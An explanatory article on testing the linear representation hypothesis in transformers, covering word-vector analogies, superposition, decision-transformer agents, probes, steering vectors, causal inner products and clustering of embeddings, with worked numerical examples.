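# Testing whether transformers represent groups of related inputs as linear directions

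## Embeddings, directions and agents that predict actions

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the moves of a game, and predicts what comes next. It turns each item into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then adjusts the vectors in stages. A vector marks a point in space, so we can use geometry to study what the network has learned. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a property of the input corresponds to a direction in that space, so vectors for inputs with the property lie further along the direction than vectors for inputs without it. Suppose an agent in a simulated maze must treat keys and balls differently. If the hypothesis holds for that agent and that distinction, a single direction separates key from ball wherever the object is in the maze.

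Linear directions appeal to interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, because they are simple to look for and alter. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, some direction will separate almost any small collection of inputs, whether or not the network uses that direction, so it is easy to find one by accident.

### From tokens to the residual stream

The items in the sequence are called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one, and in an agent it can be an observation or an action. The model first assigns each token a vector, called its embedding, regardless of the tokens around it. For example, the word "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" as in "bank account".

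*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers as adding to a running total called the residual stream. Each position in the sequence has its own residual stream, a vector that starts as the embedding. Every layer takes a linear projection of this vector as input, computes an output and adds it back to the vector. After any layer, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A vector taken from one of these later stages is called an activation.

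Attention layers move information between positions. For each position, they score the earlier ones for relevance, convert the scores into weights, and add in a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The other layers work on each position separately. An unembedding step then converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each possible output. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the current one. An embedding can therefore contain only information about the item itself, and anything that depends on context has to be looked for in the activations.

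The same paper explains that researchers look for directions, instead of inspecting the numbers in a vector one at a time, because nothing in the architecture gives an individual coordinate a meaning of its own. Rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would produce a model that behaves identically.

### A direction as a measuring axis

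The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (5, 0) = 15 + 0 = 15. Dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Both vectors in the example have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 15/25, or 0.6.

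A direction is a vector of length 1, and a vector's dot product with it measures how far the vector extends along that direction. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 5 for (3, 4), −5 for (−3, −4), and 0 for (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to it. It is also 5 for (−1, 7), although that vector points 45 degrees away from (3, 4). If this direction represented "key", (3, 4) and (−1, 7) could represent keys in different parts of a maze. Their cosine similarity is about 0.71, so a method that compares whole vectors would rate them as moderately similar and would not show that they have the same component along the key direction.

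Outputs also correspond to directions. Apart from a constant and a rescaling step that many models apply at the end, an output's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final activation with that output's vector. The logit for "left" minus the logit for "right", called a logit difference, therefore measures the final activation along the difference between the two output vectors.

### Word vectors and the analogy test

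The idea that meaning lies along directions became well known through word embeddings, some years before transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined the word vectors that an older kind of network learned from 320 million words of broadcast news. The step from "apples" to "apple" was roughly the same vector as the step from "cars" to "car". The step from "man" to "woman", added to "king", gave a point very close to "queen". As a two-dimensional illustration, suppose man is at (1, 1), woman at (1, 3) and king at (4, 1). Then king − man + woman is (4, 3). If queen lies near that point, the first coordinate measures royalty and the second measures gender.

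This arithmetic became a standard test. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", one computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Mikolov and colleagues answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions this way, while guessing gets a small fraction of a percent. A year later, *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) built vectors from counts of how often words occur near one another in 42 billion tokens of text, and reached 75% on a different set of 19,544 questions.

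That figure did not hold on a different set of questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. The GloVe vectors they trained scored 80.4% on the older set and 28.5% on BATS with the same method. The older set concentrated on a few relations, and more than half of its questions about meaning were about capitals and countries. A second model of theirs, also built from word counts, correctly answered up to 79% of the BATS questions about capitals but almost none of those that pair an animal with its shelter.

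Even successful results on the analogy test need careful interpretation. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) showed that the test works only because researchers exclude the words in the question as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word to the computed point was the third word of the question 93% of the time, as if king − man + woman gave "king". Skipping the step and returning the nearest neighbour of the third word got 70% of plurals right, and taking the step backwards still got 45%. Much of the score on plurals may therefore reflect only that plurals lie close to their singulars, as "bananas" does to "banana".

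*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) directly measures whether the steps between related words are parallel, and finds them more parallel than expected by chance. On its consistency score, where 0.5 is chance, averages for the real BATS pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. However, the absolute degree of parallelism was low, between 0.03 and 0.30. These results suggest that some relations have a usable direction while others have a faint one or none, and that a headline accuracy can't distinguish these cases without a baseline.

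*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a decent explanation for the relations that do work. It treats each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and assumes that each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. Independent effects multiply as probabilities, so their logarithms add. Vectors built from the logarithms then contain one fixed contribution per attribute, and in this idealised model king − man + woman equals queen exactly. The paper also finds that the structure remains when the co-occurrences of the word pairs in the analogy are removed, because the other words still carry the pattern. The explanation depends mainly on the independence assumption, so it gives less reason to expect a linear direction where attributes interact strongly.

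### Features as directions in a crowded space

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) extended the idea from word vectors to neural networks in general. It uses "feature" loosely for a property of the input that a network represents, and calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction. When two features are present, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions and x₁ and x₂ are their strengths. Recognising a feature may take a complicated, nonlinear computation, but the final step from features to the vector that stores them must be linear. The paper considers this the natural format for a network because most of a network's computation is linear.

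The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread quickly after that. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found five papers using it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They also complain that few authors treat the hypothesis as something evidence could refute, which requires naming the model, layer, feature and dataset.

A network can store more features than its space has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress artificial features into a few dimensions and then recover them. When each feature was rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so the feature vectors could not all be at right angles. With five features in two dimensions, the vectors pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. If each vector has length 1, a feature at full strength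 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction, even when the neighbours are absent. The network can remove small false readings with a threshold, but the errors add up when several features occur together. A weak positive reading along a direction may therefore come from some other feature.

The simplest form of superposition is the antipodal pair, two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. One feature is stored as 1 and the other as −1. This saves space, but if both features are present at once they cancel, and the network cannot distinguish that case from neither being present. This doesn't matter if the two never occur together. A key and a ball cannot occupy the same square of a grid, so they are natural candidates, and in MemoryDT, a small gridworld agent, their embeddings do form such pairs. The 2022 experiments used tiny networks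 and synthetic data, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear which results carry over to real networks.

### How an agent becomes a sequence model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which returns a new observation and a numerical reward after each action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and a record of one run is a trajectory. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats a trajectory much like a sentence. It replaces each reward with the reward-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that moment to the end, and writes the run as a repeating triple of reward-to-go, observation and action. If each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, a run that reaches the goal in three steps has rewards-to-go of −3, −2 and −1.

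Each triple becomes three tokens. A separate learned layer turns each kind of item into an embedding, and an image-processing network handles observations that are pictures. The model adds the same learned time-step vector to all three embeddings. The transformer predicts each action from the activation at the observation just before it, which depends only on that position and earlier ones. It is trained to match the recorded actions.

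To run the agent, a user supplies a starting observation and a target return. The model produces an action, the environment responds, and the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target before the next step. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a graph, with no expert demonstrations. When they set a high target return, the model produced shortest paths.

Changing the requested return can completely change an agent's behaviour. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* describes a one-layer model that controls an agent in a grid of moving obstacles. When the requested return is −1, the agent walks into an obstacle. When it is 0, the agent avoids both the obstacles and the goal, and when it is 0.9, the agent heads for the goal. The embedding of the requested return, called the reward-to-go, has a dot product of about 1.13 with the direction for "forward"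 minus "right", so it favours "forward" over "right". But this embedding is at a different position from the one where the model predicts the action, so it affects the action only if attention moves its information there.

### Three kinds of training

Imitation, also called behaviour cloning, trains a model to reproduce recorded actions, both good and bad. Offline reinforcement learning also trains on fixed recordings, but uses their rewards to aim for better behaviour than the average recording shows. The decision transformer is an offline reinforcement learning method because the requested return determines which kind of recorded behaviour it continues. In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts during training and is adjusted according to the rewards it collects.

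The decision transformer is close to imitation. Chen and colleagues used the same design without reward-to-go as a cloning baseline. On recordings from the learning history of a simulated hopping robot, where quality varied a lot, cloning scored 27.6 and the decision transformer 82.7, on a scale where an expert scores 100. On recordings from a single mediocre policy for a walking robot, cloning scored slightly higher, 77.3 to 74.0. They also found that cloning only the best portion of a large dataset can match or beat other offline methods.

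These differences affect what a direction found in a model is evidence of. Training a model on recordings encourages it to represent whatever helps predict the recorded actions, including the habits of whoever produced them. An agent trained online generates its own data, and reward shapes its representations rather than recorded actions. Both kinds of training can appear in one experiment. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* used trajectories from an agent trained online with proximal policy optimisation, a common reward-based method. A separate transformer then learned to predict those trajectories. Finding a direction in the transformer does not show that the original agent had one too.

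### When two observations mean the same thing

"Semantic" has its everyday sense when applied to words, but it needs a different one for an agent. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* ties semantic similarity to the actions the model should take after an observation, in addition to how often observations occur together. Two observations belong to the same semantic group when the model should take the same action after both, even if they look different. For example, a key two squares ahead and a key off to the left can both mean "the instruction is a key".

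Grouping inputs by "the same action" has to take later actions into account as well. For example, an agent that must remember an object and turn towards its match at the end of a corridor first walks forward whichever object it has seen, and its actions differ only at the turn. The group also depends on the requested return. In the obstacle grid, an agent with a goal square straight ahead should move forward if the target return is 0.9 and avoid the square if it is 0, so the observation alone does not determine the group.

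Agents trained by reward seem to form groups of roughly this kind. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, used games that generate a new layout for every episode, because in a game with fixed scenes, states with the same meaning also tend to look alike. Their agents' states fell into clusters that people could describe as skills, and 15 human judges gave average ratings above 4 out of 5 on seven of nine combinations of statement and game. This evidence is limited because the clustering component was trained together with the agent and made the clusters tighter, while a standard agent without it showed no clear clusters in the same kind of plot. Clusters also don't establish a direction. Vectors can lie close together without any single axis separating them from the rest, and they can have the same value along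 an axis while lying far apart, as (3, 4) and (−1, 7) do.

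## Stating the hypothesis so that a test can refute it

The linear representation hypothesis is usually stated as "neural networks represent features as directions". This doesn't specify how many features the hypothesis covers, in which networks, or how accurately a direction has to capture each feature. Without those details, almost any experimental result is compatible with the hypothesis.

### Strong and weak versions

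*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all or the vast majority of the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that only some or many are. Smith considered the weak version well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features does not show that the rest are linear too. For example, a chess program could move its knights correctly using a collection of heuristics, without any direction that represents the rule for how knights move.

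Lee and colleagues state the strong version without allowing for exceptions, which makes it easy to refute. A single feature that a network uses but doesn't store as a direction is enough to refute it, and researchers have found several. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because it covers only "some" features. If a probe finds no direction for a feature, a defender can reply that the feature wasn't one of them. Successful tests are also hard to generalize from. A direction that turns "king" into "queen" is little evidence about how a model represents gender stereotypes in sentences about nurses, and a result in one language model may not hold in another.

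### Fixing the model, layer, feature and data

Lee and colleagues propose making a claim about one feature at a time. Their definition has two parts. Formation means that a linear function can read the feature from the model's activations, and use means that the model's output depends on it. Formation holds if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

E[ ℓ( W h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε, for inputs x drawn from D.

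Here D is the distribution of inputs the claim covers, and h(x) is a particular model's activation for input x at a particular layer and position. The readout is W h(x) + b. For a yes-or-no feature, W is a single row, so the readout is the dot product of h(x) with one direction (up to scale), plus a constant b that sets the threshold. The label y(x) is the true value of the feature, the loss ℓ measures how wrong the readout is, and E averages the loss over D. The tolerance ε is the largest average loss that still counts as success. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is one minus the accuracy, so ε = 0.05 requires at least 95% accuracy.

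Changing any of these items can change the result. Linear probes on a network trained on Othello games do poorly at distinguishing black discs from white ones, but are almost perfect at distinguishing the current player's discs from the opponent's. It also matters whether the label is the truth or the model's own answer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, struggled to recognise subjective sentences, yet a linear probe on its middle layers could approximately recover its wrong answers. The paper also points out that a model that gives the same answer to every input passes trivially, because a probe with all its weights at zero reproduces that answer perfectly. D therefore needs a reasonable mix of cases with and without the feature.

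A formation claim fails if every choice of W and b leaves the average loss above ε. The activation might still contain the information in a form that a nonlinear probe could recover.

Testing the use claim requires an intervention, which replaces h(x) with an altered activation while the model runs. The model uses the representation if its output then changes as it would if the feature were different. The formation claim can be true without the use claim being true, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses.

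A change in the output also doesn't establish that the direction behind it represents the intended concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tests this for steering vectors, which people add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. The test uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation using a few of them. If a steering vector encodes a concept, it should decompose into the autoencoder's features for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the model Gemma-2-2B, the right features appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. This result contradicts the prediction, but the prediction also assumes that the autoencoder's dictionary contains the right directions.

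### Parallel pairs, probes and added vectors

An earlier, widely cited paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), tries to make the hypothesis precise using pairs of words that differ in a single concept. It distinguishes three meanings that researchers had given to "linear representation". In the subspace sense, the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" lie along a shared line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

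At the last layer, the subspace notion directly gives a way to measure a concept. The model's log-odds for "queen" over "king" are its logit difference, h · (g(queen) − g(king)), where h is the final activation and g gives a word's output vector. If g(female word) − g(male word) is a positive multiple of one vector w for every male–female pair, then the log-odds for every pair are a positive multiple of h · w, so w works as a probe without any training. A probe trained to detect gender could partly learn to detect French if the French texts in its dataset were mostly about men, but w avoids this problem.

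Changing gender by intervention means adding a vector v to h that raises h · w without changing h · z, where z is the corresponding vector for any concept that can vary independently of gender. So v · w must be positive and v · z must be zero. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and English-versus-French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are all words, but English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. The vector w itself may not work as v, because it need not be perpendicular to z.

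Training does not determine the angle between w and z, because the training objective depends only on the model's predictions, and the angle can change without changing them. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every output vector and halve the first coordinate of every final activation. An activation (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4) and an output vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but their dot product is still 7, so the predictions stay the same. The angles between output vectors change, however. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, while their new versions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Any invertible matrix applied to the output vectors can be undone in the activations in the same way.

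Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular by definition. To estimate it, they assume that in a word picked at random from the vocabulary, one such concept is uncorrelated with another. This leads them to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. It records how much the vectors vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. In the example, suppose the output vectors originally had variance 1 in both coordinates and no correlation. After the doubling, the variances are 4 and 1, so the causal inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is (2 × 2)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0, and the vectors are perpendicular again. The vector to add for an intervention is C⁻¹w. Under this inner product, one direction thus serves as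 the shared line, the probe and the steering vector. The theory does allow other choices that satisfy the same conditions, and the authors took the simplest.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than the differences between 100,000 random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The paper left each pair out of the direction it was tested against, so a pair could not contribute to its own score. The paper also added the male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the". As the vector's strength increased, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

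They also presented the near-zero inner products between separable concepts as evidence, but this evidence is much weaker. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, pointed out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular anyway. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is typically about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.016 for n = 4,096. Multiplying by C⁻¹ spreads the vectors out further. Golechha's group ran the code from a follow-up paper by Park's group and found the same geometry for nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and for output vectors from an untrained model. Words for joy were roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point in the opposite direction.

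A near-zero inner product is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned. The objection does not explain why real pairs align better than random ones, or why the intervention works. Park and colleagues also found larger inner products between related concepts, such as different verb forms, which random vectors would not produce.

### Which representations count as the same

The doubled coordinate raises a more general problem, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes explicit. If two sets of activations differ only by a change of coordinates, a claim about "the representation" should be true of both or false of both. But researchers rarely state which changes of coordinates they mean. Yao and colleagues specify them with a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. The group's action is how those transformations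 change the activations and anything computed from them. Each choice of group gives a different hypothesis.

| Changes that only redescribe the activations | What they preserve | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Parallel lines, linear separability | A probe with a threshold can read "key" |
| Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shift | Angles as well | The directions for "key" and "left" are nearly perpendicular |
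| Rotation, reflection, shift | Lengths as well | Adding a vector of length 3 changes the action |

Lee and colleagues' formation claim belongs in the top row, because W and b can absorb any invertible change. Cosine similarities belong in the stricter middle row. The fitting method also matters, because many people train probes with a penalty on large weights, which makes the result depend on lengths.

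In this argument, a displacement (the step from one activation to another) is also a different kind of object from a probe's weight vector. The two are easy to confuse because they have the same number of coordinates. If we halve the first coordinate of every activation, the first coordinate of every displacement halves too, but the probe's first weight has to double to keep the readout the same. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore assumes a particular inner product. The causal inner product is one option, so Yao and colleagues see the dispute over near-perpendicular concepts as a question about which inner product to use.

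The meaning of a vector can change within a single study. Yao and colleagues give the example of a study of how language models refuse requests, where the experimenters computed a vector by subtracting one average activation from another. They added this vector to activations in one experiment, so its length mattered, but in another they removed the component of the activations along it, so only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims about "the refusal direction".

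A reasonable objection is that training produces one specific set of weights, whose angles and lengths are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that anyone who wants to generalise has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

### Why training might produce directions

These definitions don't explain why a network would have linear features. One explanation starts from next-token prediction. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model each token as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is male or female.

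Suppose the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Log-odds are differences between logits, so if we subtract the output vectors within each male–female pair, the resulting difference vectors must all have the same dot product with a given context's activation. They can therefore differ from each other only in directions orthogonal to all these activations, and within the space the activations span, they are parallel. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, an assumption that Korchinski and colleagues' explanation of word analogies also relies on.

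Real concepts are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues give a second argument, based on contexts that do determine gender. In such a context, words of the wrong gender should have a probability close to zero, and getting closer to zero requires an ever larger difference in logits. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, therefore keeps lengthening the difference vectors. As they lengthen, they turn towards the direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin, which is the same for every pair. The proof holds the activations fixed and simplifies the loss, but simulated models also developed linear representations when the concepts were dependent.

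Both arguments are about concepts that one can read off the output token. One cannot tell from an action such as "left" whether an agent's instruction was a key, so the theorems do not cover that feature.

They also predict perfectly parallel differences, and trained networks usually fall short of that. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out why in a small linear network that sees shapes in two colours. They measured the cosine similarity, α, between the circle-to-square step among red objects and the same step among blue ones. At the end of training,

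α = (1 − s)/(1 + s), with s = √(rₓ r_y).

The ratio rₓ compares the variation in the inputs that depends on the combination of shape and colour with the variation that depends on shape alone. The ratio r_y does the same for the training targets. If both ratios are 0.25, α is 0.6, and if either is zero, α is 1.

For an agent, position could replace colour, and α would measure whether "key" has the same direction wherever the key is. α also affects how well a probe transfers. Yang and colleagues estimate the error of a shape probe trained on red objects and tested on blue ones. If the two shapes are four standard deviations apart among the blue objects, their formula gives an error of about 2% when α is 1 and 12% when it is 0.6. Training a probe at some positions and testing it at others is therefore a much better check than training and testing it on a mix of all positions.

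Frequency in the training data seems to matter too. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they looked for one linear map from the model's activation for the subject ("France") to its final activation for the answer ("Paris"). They scored each map by how often an edit based on it changed the model's answer to that of another example. The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. Nearly perfect linear maps appeared once pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times in the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for a model with 6 billion, and 4,000 times for a model with 1 billion.

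The models knew some relations that had no good linear map. The larger OLMo model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. These results are correlations, and nobody has shown that adding more examples of a rare relation would make it linear. If the pattern extends to agents, directions should be weaker for situations that are rare in the recorded trajectories.

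### The last layer and the middle layers

The theorems of Park and Jiang apply only to the activation just before the output scores, because they rely on the formula that turns that activation into probabilities. Experiments usually find the clearest linear features in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer language model in which probing and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Valer and colleagues' probes found surface features in early layers and more abstract ones mostly in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues also note that the known nonlinear representations come most often from the last layer, the only place where the theory predicts linear ones. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

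For now, the theory gives little reason to expect a direction at any particular middle layer, so each claim needs its own experiment. The claim must specify the layer before testing begins. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best score has given the hypothesis many chances to pass, and should confirm the result on new data.

### "The instruction is a key", written out

Take again the agent that has to remember an object and turn towards its match at the end of a corridor. The remembered object, either a key or a ball, is its instruction. A testable claim about this agent could have the following parts:

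- The model is one trained decision transformer, with its weights fixed.
- The activation comes from the residual stream after the middle layer, at the latest observation, when the agent reaches the end of the corridor.
- The feature y(x) is 1 if the instruction was a key and 0 if it was a ball, according to the environment's own record.
- The data are new episodes with the same requested return. Keys and balls are equally common as instructions, and the matching object is equally often on the left and on the right, so neither the view nor the correct turn reveals the instruction.
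- The loss counts errors, and the tolerance is 5%.

The formation claim is that a single direction and threshold can identify the instruction in at least 95% of these episodes. To test it, we train a linear classifier on separate episodes, adding more until its accuracy stops improving. An error rate above 5% on the episodes not used for training would refute the claim.

We test the use claim on episodes in which the agent was about to turn the correct way. We shift each activation along the difference between the average key activation and the average ball activation, until the classifier's readout has the same size but the opposite sign. The shift needs no special inner product because it doesn't use the classifier's weights as a displacement. If the agent uses the direction, it should now turn towards the other object, so the logit difference between "left" and "right" should change sign.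 We could require this in at least 90% of episodes. That figure and the 5% tolerance are judgement calls, so we have to choose them before running the test. If the sign changes in fewer than 90% of episodes, the use claim is false for this layer and this intervention, even if the formation claim is true.

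## Finding candidate groups by clustering

To test "the instruction is a key", we had to know which feature to look for. If we don't, we can use a clustering algorithm, which needs no labels, to find groups of a model's vectors that lie close together, then look for what the inputs in each group have in common. This gives us candidate features to test, but which groups we find depends on several choices.

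Suppose an agent has embeddings for a key and a ball at each of two positions, A and B, and the embeddings have only two coordinates. The key's embedding is (3, 1) at A and (3, −1) at B, and the ball's is (−3, 1) at A and (−3, −1) at B. The first coordinate represents the object and the second represents its position. In a real model the embeddings would have hundreds of coordinates, and we wouldn't know what they represented.

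### Preparing the vectors

The first step is to collect the vectors, which for activations means choosing a layer and a sample of inputs. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered activations from the language model BERT. They started with about 5 million tokens of news text and, to save memory, kept about 210,000, discarding function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This also stops a few common words from dominating the sample.

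Next, we check the vectors' lengths. Embeddings start out random, and those of items that rarely occur in training may hardly change. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so it can't be used to tell these embeddings from trained ones. The embeddings in MemoryDT started with a length of about 0.32, and *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* left out those shorter than 0.8 when it compared cosines between pairs.

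Short vectors do not always belong to rare items, however. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) trained language models that use the same vectors for input and output, so every token's vector changes at every step. With the standard training algorithm, Adam, rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors, with correlations between length and frequency of −0.41 to −0.66. It is therefore safer to count how often each item occurs in the training data as well as measuring its vector's length.

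We then decide whether to centre the vectors by subtracting their average from each one. A large average makes even unrelated vectors look similar. If we give all four toy embeddings a third coordinate of 6, the cosine between the key at A and the ball at B rises from −1 to 0.57. In general, if the average vector is r times as long as a typical embedding, two otherwise unrelated embeddings have a cosine of about r². In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models, r was between 0.40 and 0.82, which gives cosines of about 0.16 to 0.67 for unrelated words.

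They trace this shift to Adam. At each training step, the correct token's output vector moves towards the activation and the others move away from it. Under plain gradient descent these movements cancel, so the average output vector stays where it is. Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens, so the movements no longer cancel. When they gave every token the same step size, the average nearly vanished in the smaller models and shrank a lot in the larger ones. In models with up to 760 million parameters, the correlation between cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.03–0.16 to 0.55–0.58. The larger models improved less, from about 0.54 to 0.67. Subtracting the average after training might not help as much, because the new method changed the training itself.

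Centring a small group makes its vectors point away from each other on average, whatever they represent. The centred vectors add up to zero, so if all n have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1). Two vectors always become perfect opposites, and four vectors of equal length have an average cosine of −1/3. When looking for antipodal pairs, we should therefore subtract the average of a much larger set, such as the whole vocabulary.

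Normalising divides each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters. This is useful if length mostly reflects frequency, but it discards information if length indicates how strongly a feature is present. It also gives barely trained vectors the same weight as the rest. The toy embeddings are already centred and all have a length of √10, so we can go straight to their cosine similarities:

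| | Key at A | Key at B | Ball at A | Ball at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key at A | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Key at B | 0.8 | 1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Ball at A | −0.8 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ball at B | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

### Merging vectors into clusters

Agglomerative clustering starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. If we define distance as one minus the cosine, the two keys are 0.2 apart, and so are the two balls. A key and a ball are at least 1.8 apart. The algorithm therefore merges the keys, then the balls, and joins the two pairs last. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at any distance between 0.2 and 1.8 gives one cluster of keys and one of balls.

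Once clusters contain several vectors, we need a rule for the distance between them, called the linkage:

| Linkage | Distance between two clusters | Clusters it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Single | The distance between their closest members | Long chains |
| Complete | The distance between their furthest members | Compact clusters |
| Average | The average over all pairs of members | A compromise between the two |
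| Ward | How much a merge increases the total squared distance to the cluster averages | Round clusters of similar size |

In the toy example, all four rules give the same answer. Under Ward linkage, merging the keys adds 2 to the total squared distance, while the final merge adds 36. The rules disagree when intermediate vectors link two groups. Suppose 19 vectors are spaced 10 degrees apart over a half circle. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.98, so single linkage puts all 19 in one cluster at a distance of about 0.02, although the first and last vectors point in opposite directions. This failure is called chaining. Complete linkage would not join the two ends until the distance reached 2.

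The main alternative is k-means. We choose the number of clusters, k, and place k centres at random. The algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It can stop at a poor grouping. For example, with k = 2 and starting centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1), it groups the toy embeddings by position, which gives a total squared distance of 36, compared with 4 for grouping by object. Researchers therefore run it from several random starts and keep the grouping with the smallest total.

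*To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) notes that k-means assumes nearly round clusters with similar numbers of points. This matters when the real groups differ greatly in size, as words do in frequency. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) clustered speech segments to find recurring words. With 7,776 clusters, it measured how well each method recovered distinct words, using a 0 to 100 score that combines precision and recall. Agglomerative clustering scored 33.1 and k-means scored 17.2.

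But k-means can also do better than Ward linkage. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) compared the methods on 245,000 vectors from a BERT model trained to label parts of speech. A cluster counted as a match if at least 95% of its words had the same part of speech. About 60% of the k-means clusters matched, compared with 48% of the Ward clusters. Ward linkage also produced more small clusters and a longer tail of large ones. The model had learned these categories from labels, so the test may favour k-means more than a search for unknown groups would.

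Agglomerative clustering needs much more memory than k-means because it compares every pair of vectors. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agglomerative clustering needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors, while k-means needed 17.5 gigabytes for 500,000. This isn't a problem for a gridworld agent with a few hundred vocabulary items.

The number of clusters is hard to choose. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard methods, found neither reliable, and settled on 1,000 by experiment. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a claim that when different language models are asked for a metaphor about time, their answers form two clusters. Across 12 topics, every method gave more than two clusters, but one gave between 6 and 17 and another between 20 and 52. A group is more convincing if it still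 appears when the method and the number of clusters change.

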